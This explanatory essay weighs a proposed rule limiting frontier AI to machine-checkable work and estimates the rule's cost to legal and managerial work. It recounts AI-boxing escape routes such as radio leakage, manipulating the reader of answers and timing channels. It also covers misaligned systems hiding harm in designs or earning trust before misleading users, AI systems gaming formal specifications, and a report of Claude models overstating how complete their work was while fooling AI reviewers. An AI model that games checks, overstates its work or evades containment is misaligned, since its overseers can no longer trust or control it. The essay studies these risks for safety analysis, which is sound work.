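# Confining frontier AI to verifiable work: what it would cost and whether it could be enforced

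## What the restriction is and why it was proposed

The restriction is a proposed safety rule for frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems of their time. It would let people use these systems only for work whose outputs someone can reliably check. The rule would permit machine-checked proofs and software tested against a precise specification, but forbid legal judgment, management, strategy and open-ended research. Its appeal is that people could use very capable systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy.

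When a mathematician gives an AI system a theorem to prove, the system can return a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a proof checker goes through every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. When a foreign ministry asks the same system what to concede in a trade negotiation, the system might return a ten-page memo. Officials can read the memo and find it sensible, but they have no comparable program to check it.

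The first job can be enormous and still be quick to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how users of the proof checker Lean certified a proof 17 million lines long. A mathematician had made the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it with no human-readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The fastest independent checker needed under four minutes on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The checks ran on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the source files could not reach them. Nobody had to follow the argument or trust Claude to certify the proof.

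### Three kinds of check

A checkable output is a result that someone can verify at acceptable cost and in time, without trusting the system that produced it. Whether an output qualifies depends on the kind of check available. A hard check is a mechanical test, such as a proof checker or a test suite that runs a program against its specification. A soft check is a judgment by a person or another model. A delayed check must wait for later events.

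The ministry has a soft check and a delayed check on the memo, and both are poor. The soft check is for officials to read the memo and judge it, but a memo written to persuade would pass whether or not its advice was good, and a system more capable than the officials is well placed to write one. The delayed check is the outcome of the talks, which comes after ministers have signed and does not show how the talks would have gone with different advice.

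This matters because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose a system is misaligned and would mislead its users given the chance. If a mathematician asks it for a proof, it can return a valid one, an invalid one that the checker rejects, or nothing. None of these leaves the mathematician believing a false theorem. But the same system can do damage when a ministry asks it for negotiating advice, because the ministry is protected only if the system's goals are good. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The paper's example is a verifier for the proof language Metamath, which takes 300 lines of Python and runs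 in time proportional to the length of the proof.

So a hard check shifts the burden from the AI system to the checker, and the checker is a much smaller thing to get right. It still has to be right. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw of the kind that can let a false proof through. A more ordinary failure is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, advises readers to run several tests on AI-written Lean code before they believe what people say about it. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's count: of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that never stated the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

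Software has the same weak point. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the output of automated solvers, with no agent or solver trusted by default. People must still trust a short list of compilers, parsers and proof-checking kernels, plus the specifications. The paper recommends focusing human attention on the specifications. A hard check therefore removes the need to trust the AI to be honest about whether the output meets the specification, but it doesn't show whether the specification itself is right.

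### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes the idea of accepting only checked proofs from an AI. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. Yudkowsky reaches the idea through an imagined argument between Alice and Bob, part of which is still in note form. Alice wants a safe AI and keeps narrowing what it may output, while Bob points out what could still go wrong.

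Alice first proposes a plain oracle. Bob replies that it is safe only to the extent that its makers can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to state formally. He adds that an AI able to act in the world might protect people from other dangerous AIs, and that an oracle gives up much of that power. The loss would not be worthwhile if the oracle were only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

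Alice then puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the transistors also give off radio waves. She wraps the system in three layers of simulation and withholds all facts about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, and Bob replies that it may work out a great deal from its own code. She cuts the answer to a few bits. When Bob objects that the timing of the answer also carries information, she has it sent at a fixed time.

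Bob then asks what interesting use anyone could make of a few bits. Alice suggests asking the system which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. This is the case of the ministry's adviser again, with the answer limited to one bit. The limit doesn't help, because nobody can check the answer and it still decides what a government does. If the system's goals are wrong, it may pick whichever policy leads toward a hostile AI later on, and Bob thinks it could coordinate with such a future system even from inside the box.

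In her last step, Alice changes the AI's task to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this complete system might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless."

Alice protests that the machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis, or push mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob asks how that saves the world. Speaking as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of safe AI, he says that most of the work there is thinking up theorems and very little is proving them. Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but would advance his own by only a week or a month. When she offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, he objects that this reopens the channel, because an AI that proposes a design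 for other AIs, with a proof attached, could hide something deadly in the design.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who spell out how they would use a restricted AI tend to find it either not very safe or not very useful. The restriction is a bet that some point on Alice's path is both safe and useful. Whether it succeeds depends on how much valuable work AI can still do when only checkable outputs are allowed, and on whether anyone could enforce that limit on a whole industry or a rival state.

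"Useless" is also relative to Bob's standard, which is a single achievement large enough to protect the world from every other AI. A chip designer or a bank with old software to replace would need much less, and Bob himself concedes that the oracle could bring decades of progress in some fields. His argument is a reason not to rely on the oracle to protect the world, but it doesn't show how much the permitted work would be worth to an economy.

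*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a later essay, disputes the charge even on Bob's terms. It shows how to get whole designs out of the same one-bit machine. The user asks whether any design shorter than some number of bits meets a formal specification, and adjusts the number until the shortest length is known. Then the user asks whether such a design of that length begins with a 0, and so on, one bit per question. A "yes" is easy to confirm because the design itself is the evidence, but a "no" is harder because the AI has to show that no such design exists. For this the essay uses interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover using random choices that the prover cannot see. In principle, such a verifier can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took.

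The user gets the alphabetically first of the shortest designs, so the AI has no choice about which design to hand over. The essay calls software and hardware design by this method "pretty clearly possible" and molecular manufacturing uncertain. It acknowledges two large problems. The first is that most of the questions people care about have no mathematical definition. The second, which the essay calls a potentially fatal obstacle, is that an AI could stay silent on some questions to steer its users toward others.

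The restriction is looser than either scheme. It lets the proof or program out of the box, whereas Alice lets out only a verdict, and the AI chooses among all the outputs that would pass. A program that meets its specification can also do things the specification doesn't cover. The restriction keeps the provability oracle's principle that outputs should pass a check that does not rely on the system before they reach the world, but it gives up some of the oracle's safety to regain some usefulness.

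### Other places to draw the line

Several better-known proposals also try to keep the benefits of AI while holding back the dangerous part. They limit different things, so estimates of their costs do not apply directly to the restriction.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would restrict AI by the properties of the system rather than by the work it does. He would bar only systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he calls everything short of that Tool AI. A capable, general system that passively answers questions counts as Tool AI, so the foreign ministry could keep the adviser it would lose under the restriction. Aguirre would forbid anyone to build a fully autonomous, general and superhuman system, even one that satisfied the restriction by releasing only checked proofs.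 He also wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run models, whereas the restriction limits use but not training.

In "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on alternatives, Aguirre argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at Tool AI, though he accepts slower medical progress as a real loss. His rule would keep advice, analysis and open-ended scientific help. Confining AI to verifiable work would give up most of these, so his optimism is weak evidence about how much would be lost under that restriction.

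In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, including the task of building more services. He argues that these "comprehensive AI services" can supply everything a single general agent could. In his account, safety comes mainly from the narrow focus of each service and from people who guide and monitor the whole, and less from whether the work can be checked. His standard example of a safe service is language translation, which has only soft checks, and he thinks very capable systems can safely offer planning and design, with humans choosing among the options. He proposes no prohibition, and the restriction would forbid much of what he considers manageable.

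Like the restriction, Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on proof, but it requires proof that an action is safe rather than that an answer is correct. An AI may act in the world only if it supplies a proof that the action meets a safety specification written by people, and secure hardware checks the proof before anything happens. Without a valid proof, drones would not fly and DNA synthesis machines would not run. The scheme could in principle admit far more kinds of work than the restriction, since nobody needs to prove that a plan is the best plan. However, someone must describe the relevant part of the physical and social world in mathematics, which is much harder than stating a theorem.

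Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build a working version. In the original plan, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), frontier models would help experts write a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as harm. An AI controller could run the grid only if it came with a machine-checked certificate that the probability of harm stayed below a set limit. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

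He also asked when rivals would agree to use powerful AI only in this way. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation becomes rational if the route to safety takes less than about 15 years and yields more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Those figures concern gatekept AI and rest on modelling assumptions, so they don't measure the restriction itself, but a defender of the restriction would need figures of this kind.

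The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and moves £18m from training specialised models to tools for formal verification. Ammann also warns that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it, so even permitted work may pile up waiting to be checked. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change. The original plan allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would stay out of general circulation, but the pace of progress has ruled that out.

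## How a task is sorted into permitted or forbidden work

Anyone who wants to obey the restriction has to decide, for each piece of work, which side it falls on. The thing to sort is a single output, such as a list or a program, because one job usually yields several outputs of very different kinds. Sorting takes four steps:

1. Name the output, meaning whatever people will rely on. If a memo recommends a price, they rely on the recommendation, however easy the memo's arithmetic is to check.
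2. Name the check that would catch an error in it without trusting the system.
3. Price the check, including expert time and any time spent waiting for an answer.
4. Compare that price with what the task is worth.

The AI may do the work if the check costs less than the work is worth and gives its result in time to be useful.

The effort needed to check a result has little to do with how hard the task is. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check, while a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. People can also make checking easier in advance. Once engineers have written test cases with good coverage, they can quickly check any number of programs against them.

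### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this comparison into formulas. They give each task *i* a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where H is the amount of information the task demands, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a company's own records. More computing power or more data makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify is

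$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

where w is the checker's wage, S_nm is the checker's experience and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time before the truth about the output comes out. That takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Waiting counts as a cost even when nobody is working, because the checker remains liable for any error that nobody has found yet.

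Some invented figures show how much the latency matters. Suppose a checker with one unit of experience costs £300 an hour. Checking for an error that shows up within six minutes costs £30. Checking for one that takes three years (about 26,000 hours) to show up costs £7.9m. An expert with ten times the experience who charges three times as much cuts both costs by 70%. But if that expert charges twelve times as much, both checks cost 20% more than they did with the first checker. Catalini and his co-authors call this a potential "verification cost disease".

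They then add up the tasks that meet each condition:

$$m_A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}[c_A(i) < w]\,di \qquad\qquad m_H = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}[c_H(i) < B]\,di$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, so each integral is simply a share of all tasks. The first, m_A, is the share that machines can do for less than a human wage. The second, m_H, is the share that people can verify within a budget B, the most anyone would pay for the check. Suppose m_A is 70% and m_H is 50%. The tasks that meet both conditions could then make up anything from 20% to 50% of the total, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The two costs together define four zones:

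| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The restriction permits tasks in the left-hand column and forbids those in the right. Its opportunity cost today lies almost entirely in the Runaway Risk Zone, where Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked use to be privately profitable. Forbidding AI in the Pure Tacit Zone costs little because AI can't yet do that work cheaply. But extra computing power lowers the cost to automate without changing feedback latency, so as systems improve, tasks move from the Pure Tacit Zone into the Runaway Risk Zone and the restriction's opportunity cost rises.

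The model describes an economy and proposes no such ban. It also counts more things as verification than the restriction does. For example, it treats an experienced investor who can judge a ten-year bet by intuition as having shortened the latency, although that is a soft check and may be wrong. The formulas define the shares without measuring them, so they can't be used to work out how much of the economy falls in each zone.

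### One acquisition, five outputs

A software company that is thinking of buying a smaller rival might want frontier AI to do as much of the work as possible.

The rival has 4,000 customer contracts, and the buyer needs to find every clause that lets a customer leave if the company changes hands. The AI returns a list of quoted passages. A simple program can confirm that each passage appears word for word in the right contract, which is a hard check, but it can't show that the list is complete. To test that, a lawyer can read a random sample of the contracts in which the AI found nothing. If 300 of these contain no such clause, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the contracts the AI cleared contain one. A few days of a lawyer's time costs little compared with the price of a company. However, the sample doesn't show which clauses are missing, and a system that set out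 to mislead the buyer would only need to leave out the one in the largest contract. The lawyer should therefore read the largest contracts in full.

The next task is a spreadsheet that values the rival. Software can recompute every sum and confirm that the accounts balance, but the valuation depends mostly on assumptions. One common formula divides next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With £10m of cash flow and a discount rate of 9%, the rival is worth £167m if growth is 3% a year and £200m if it is 4%. Both spreadsheets pass every mechanical test. The arithmetic is permitted work, but the growth rate is a forecast, which those tests can't verify.

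The code that moves the rival's customer records into the buyer's database has the best check of the five. Engineers can require each old record to appear exactly once in the new database with its contents intact, then run a program that compares the two databases. They can do this on a copy before anyone touches the live data.

The negotiating line has the same poor checks as the foreign ministry's memo, so it falls on the forbidden side.

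The last output is the decision on whether to buy at all. The buyer will need years to find out whether that decision was right, and will have merged the staff and closed the offices by then. The formula for the cost to verify can mislead here, because a check has to be early enough as well as affordable. It puts the cost of a three-year wait at £7.9m, which a buyer spending £167m might well accept, but paying that doesn't bring the answer any sooner.

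So the buyer could use AI on the deal and still obey the restriction. Its engineers would keep most of the help they get from AI, its lawyers and analysts would keep some, and its executives would set the price and make the decision without AI.

### Specifications that miss the point

Mathematics offers the clearest examples of a specification that doesn't match what people meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, starts from the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd. Someone could instead write, in Lean, that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. Because no prime equals 4, this statement is meaningless, yet it has a valid proof that the proof checker accepts.

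*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system for translating theorems into Lean. On its first run, the system produced five files that compiled without errors, but all five were empty. After the developers added a rule against empty files, the system produced a correct definition with no theorem attached.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. Its AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, wrote Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real mistranslations. Newer models do far better. In a one-shot test judged by GPT-5.2, 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's passed, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's own. A closer review found the translation at fault in only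 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejections. At this rate, translating textbook mathematics may soon stop being difficult.

Research mathematics is harder to state formally. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed every one. An AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of their statements. It also found that the published theorems in another 7 papers lacked a necessary assumption, usually a trivial one. The team had also rated all 207 papers that the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026 by how hard their theorems would be to state. Lean's library already had all the necessary definitions for only 40 of them, and for 30, writing the definitions alone would be a major research project. Much of mathematics will therefore remain forbidden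 until people have written the definitions it needs.

These errors matter because a system that searches hard for a proof may find the error first. The mathematician John Baez noted that the AI prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of Paul Erdős's problem 480 through a mistake in the formal statement. When the research group Epoch AI built a test from Erdős's open problems, it had a mathematician review every machine-translated statement. This review is a soft check on the specification, and the effort it takes should be counted in the third step of the sorting. It is often worthwhile, since one careful reading of a short statement can support a proof of any length.

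Specifications for software are longer, and they have to rule out unwanted behavior as well as describe wanted behavior. A presentation by Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified zlib with a flood of automatically generated inputs. Over 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors. The two bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker stall the program, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the runtime, the support code that Lean programs depend on.

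Cryptography has had similar trouble. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in a verified encryption library, two of them in the mathematical specification itself. (The company was in a public dispute with the library's makers at the time.)

The buyer's migration code could fail in a worse way by copying every record correctly but also sending them all to an outside server. Comparing the two databases would not reveal the leak. Engineers can guard against this by running the code with no network access and no permission to write anywhere except the new database. That is easy for a program that runs once, but much harder for one that has to stay connected to customers and suppliers for years.

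AI can also write the specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that, with almost no human work, study a codebase, choose what to prove about it and write the proofs. They produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. This is a good way to look for bugs, but if an untrusted AI chooses the specification, proof that the code meets it is weak evidence that the code does what people want.

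### Checks that arrive too late

There is no specification for a good negotiating line, but Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, argues that people can still assess much strategic work. They can score a system's forecasts, test it in strategy games such as Civilization 5, or ask it to predict what particular experts would conclude after long thought. They can also check an argument's consistency and its mathematics. Gooen adds that AI has improved at parts of programming that have no clear test, such as elegance and ease of maintenance, and that human strategists are hard to verify too.

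Forecasting is the best case for this view, because events show which forecasts were right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Results like that are hard to explain by luck, and a company would be foolish to ignore them when choosing an adviser.

But a track record is evidence about the system as a whole, and the restriction requires a check on each output. If an adviser is honest, a good record is strong evidence that its next answer will be good, but a misaligned adviser could earn the same record on many small questions and then mislead its users on the most important one.

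Timing is the other difficulty, because a delayed check protects people only while they can still reverse the decision. If a forecast of next month's sales turns out to be wrong, a company can usually change course. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why this kind of correction can fail when researchers use AI to do AI safety research. In most fields, they argue, later work exposes earlier mistakes, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an ether. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a new AI system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. An acquisition is far less dangerous, but it is also hard to reverse once the buyer has signed.

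### Grades from a model

Another response is to turn judgment into a score. Developers already have a strong reason to do this. They train models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that this method fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model applies one at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that compares the answer with a known correct one. The experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used prompts with about seven expert-chosen criteria each and rewarded a small model based on another model's marks. The paper describes such rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable".

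Researchers used rubrics to evaluate models before using them to train models. They have used expert rubrics to grade high-stakes professional reasoning and attempts to replicate research, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that ordinary documents will come with a checklist on which several AI models confirm that the facts are accurate and the central idea is new.

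A rubric for the buyer's negotiating memo might award marks for naming a walk-away price, considering rival bidders and covering tax. A memo could earn every mark and still advise conceding the one thing the buyer needs. The score is still a soft check because it rests on a model's judgment, even though being a number makes it look like a measurement.

Some soft checks of this kind work well. Zhang and colleagues' automatic test, which combined compilation with two AI judges, agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of 59 translated theorems. The judges' task was easier than judging work in management or law, since they were comparing two short statements of the same fact. Even so, GPT-5.2 became the least reliable part of the test when it graded models newer than itself, and most of its rejections of their work were mistakes. A developer whose grader is weaker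 than the system it grades should expect the same problem.

The evidence is worse for open-ended work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often made hard-to-check work look more complete than it was. AI reviewers sometimes believed the write-ups, occasionally even after the researcher had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Those models are no longer new, and the researcher gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts disagree and programs can't test the answer.

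Catalini and colleagues show that if AI may approve AI's work, the cost of a check becomes the lower of a person's cost and a machine's, and the machine's cost falls as computing power grows. Almost every task would soon count as affordable to verify, so a restriction that accepted AI checks would forbid almost nothing. If the checking model has the same blind spots as the model that did the work, the errors remain and users become more confident in the result.

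### A strict version and a loose version

How good a check has to be is still open, and the answer gives two quite different rules.

Under the strict version, frontier AI may produce only outputs that pass a hard check on everything people will rely on, and soft or delayed checks don't count. People must write the specification or review it before they trust the result, and any program must run where it can do nothing beyond its task.

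The loose version also allows a soft check if a qualified person can compare the output with evidence the system didn't supply, and doing so costs less than the task is worth. Both this check and a delayed check must be finished before anyone acts irreversibly on the output. Grading models may be used to find faults, but passing grades from them are never enough on their own.

There is a good case for accepting some soft checks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly how. They contrast this with tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of safety research adds up to. The loose version is meant to admit only the first sort of judgment. It would treat the acquisition as follows:

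| Output | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Quoted passages, with no claim that the list is complete | The whole list, once lawyers have read a sample and the largest contracts |
| Valuation spreadsheet | Formulas and sums, using assumptions that people supply | Also past figures that an analyst can look up, but no growth forecast |
| Data-migration code | Permitted | Permitted |
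| Negotiating line | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Whether to buy | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two versions differ most on routine professional work, where a person can check a result against documents but no program can. Under the loose version, the same output could be permitted at one firm and forbidden at another, because a firm with experienced lawyers may use a clause list that a smaller firm has no way to check, and a firm that values the deal more can justify a more expensive check. Under the strict version, an outsider with the output, the specification and the checking program could rerun the check and get the same answer.

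## What law and management would lose

Most of what lawyers and managers produce has only a soft or delayed check, so the strict version of the restriction would take frontier AI out of nearly all their work. Nobody has tested such a rule in an experiment, but in several trials researchers had some people do a task with AI and others do it without. Those without AI worked much as everyone would under a full ban, so the gap between the two groups is a reasonable first measure of the loss. It probably understates the loss for today's systems, because the trials used older models that have long been surpassed.

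### Speed and quality in legal work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two tools on upper-level law students. The tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent, a legal research product that bases its answers on real legal sources it retrieves. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that working lawyers helped devise six tasks, such as emailing a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), and that each of the 127 students did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two with no AI.

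The two AI tools, o1-preview and Vincent, saved time on five of the six legal tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the working paper's figures: 12% to 28% less time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. Quality rose on four tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Neither tool improved the quality of the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement.

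The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, but these can't all come from saving time. Cutting the time for a task by 37% raises output per hour by 59%, so any gain beyond that must come mostly from higher marks for the work.

The higher marks were mainly for clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. This is a problem for anyone relying on a soft check, because a partner who skims a clear, well-organised memo has fewer signs that something in it is wrong.

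An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Better models have since improved quality as well as speed, but people don't always get the benefit. Lawyers who wouldn't have used the models anyway would lose nothing under a ban. In *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026), 164 law students took an exam in spotting legal issues. Only 26% of the students given access to a language model without training used it, and that group did no better than students without access. About ten minutes of training raised use to 41% and raised grades by roughly a third of a letter, compared with untrained access.

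The stage at which people use AI matters too. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 students. Students who had AI from the start did 50% to 70% better at drawing together the legal sources, and worked faster. They were still ahead at the next step, which everyone did without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse.

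### Invented cases

The best-known problem with AI in law is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that doesn't exist. In the Schwarcz trial, work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while work done with Vincent contained 3, about the same as work by unaided students. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research systems that retrieve real sources.

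The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the count had roughly tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026). That is still small next to the 15 million civil cases that Americans file in state courts each year (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026), but the database can only list cases that somebody caught.

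A program can look up whether a decision exists, which is one of the few hard checks in law, and some court rules now require filers to confirm it. It is harder to establish whether the decision supports the argument. Charlotin records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones. One Pennsylvania entry from May 2026 has one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones, and a lookup would have caught only the fabricated one. Under the strict version, AI could give a lawyer a list of real decisions with word-for-word quotations, and the lawyer would have to work out what they prove.

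### Whole legal matters

Newer systems can take on an entire assignment. The legal AI company Harvey publishes the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an agent reads a client's files and produces finished documents. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the share of tasks on which the best model met every requirement rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. All three work for micro1, which makes rival legal benchmarks. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with 27%, at $10.55 and half an hour per task.

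These scores are low partly because the standard is strict. In July, on a different version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. If each task had 30 criteria and misses were independent, a model that met 93.6% of criteria would fully pass about 14% of tasks. The lawyer in charge therefore typically gets work with a couple of faults and nothing to show where they are.

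*Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes one such agent, estimates that a matter takes the agent ten minutes and a lawyer 12.6 hours. Neither figure was measured, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to review the agent's work. If a lawyer needed four hours for that review and three more to repair the work when it failed, the average matter would take about 6.4 hours at a 27% pass rate, or about half the original time. An instant agent would save only ten minutes more, while halving the review time would save two hours. As agents get faster, the time they save in law depends increasingly on how long their work takes to check.

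### Advice to managers

The main trial of AI in management dates from 2023, but no later one has tested managerial judgment as directly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it with the Boston Consulting Group and published the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave each of 758 of the firm's consultants one of two kinds of work and either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with instructions on how to use it well.

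About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks that involved inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 was good at them. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders scored their answers at 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI.

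The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer, though the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything the consultants needed. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the instructions. The recommendations became more coherent as they became less accurate, so an executive who judged them by coherence would have favoured the group that was wrong most often. The average coherence scores were 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the instructions.

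A current model might well solve that case, so the 2023 error rates are a poor guide to today's. The more lasting finding is that experienced people could not tell which tasks in their own field the AI was bad at.

A newer trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, described in the National Law Review, tested AI as a substitute for colleagues. Employees usually develop product ideas in small teams of research and commercial staff. People working alone with AI produced ideas comparable in quality to those of the teams. That saves labor, but coming up with a product is much more like the shoe task than like deciding which brand to back.

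Recent evidence on paid project work is better. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The index doesn't measure management, though, because freelancers start with a brief and deliver something the client can inspect, while managers have to decide which projects to commission and rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

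### When an average hides a loss

Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya, who bore the consequences of acting on it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that half of them could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp between May and November 2023. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, and 80% had never used generative AI.

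*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But it made businesses that were already weak do nearly 10% worse, while stronger ones may have done over 15% better. If the two groups are the same size, these effects average to a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to detect amid the normal variation in small businesses' results. Someone who saw only the average would therefore miss the harm to half the owners who used the adviser.

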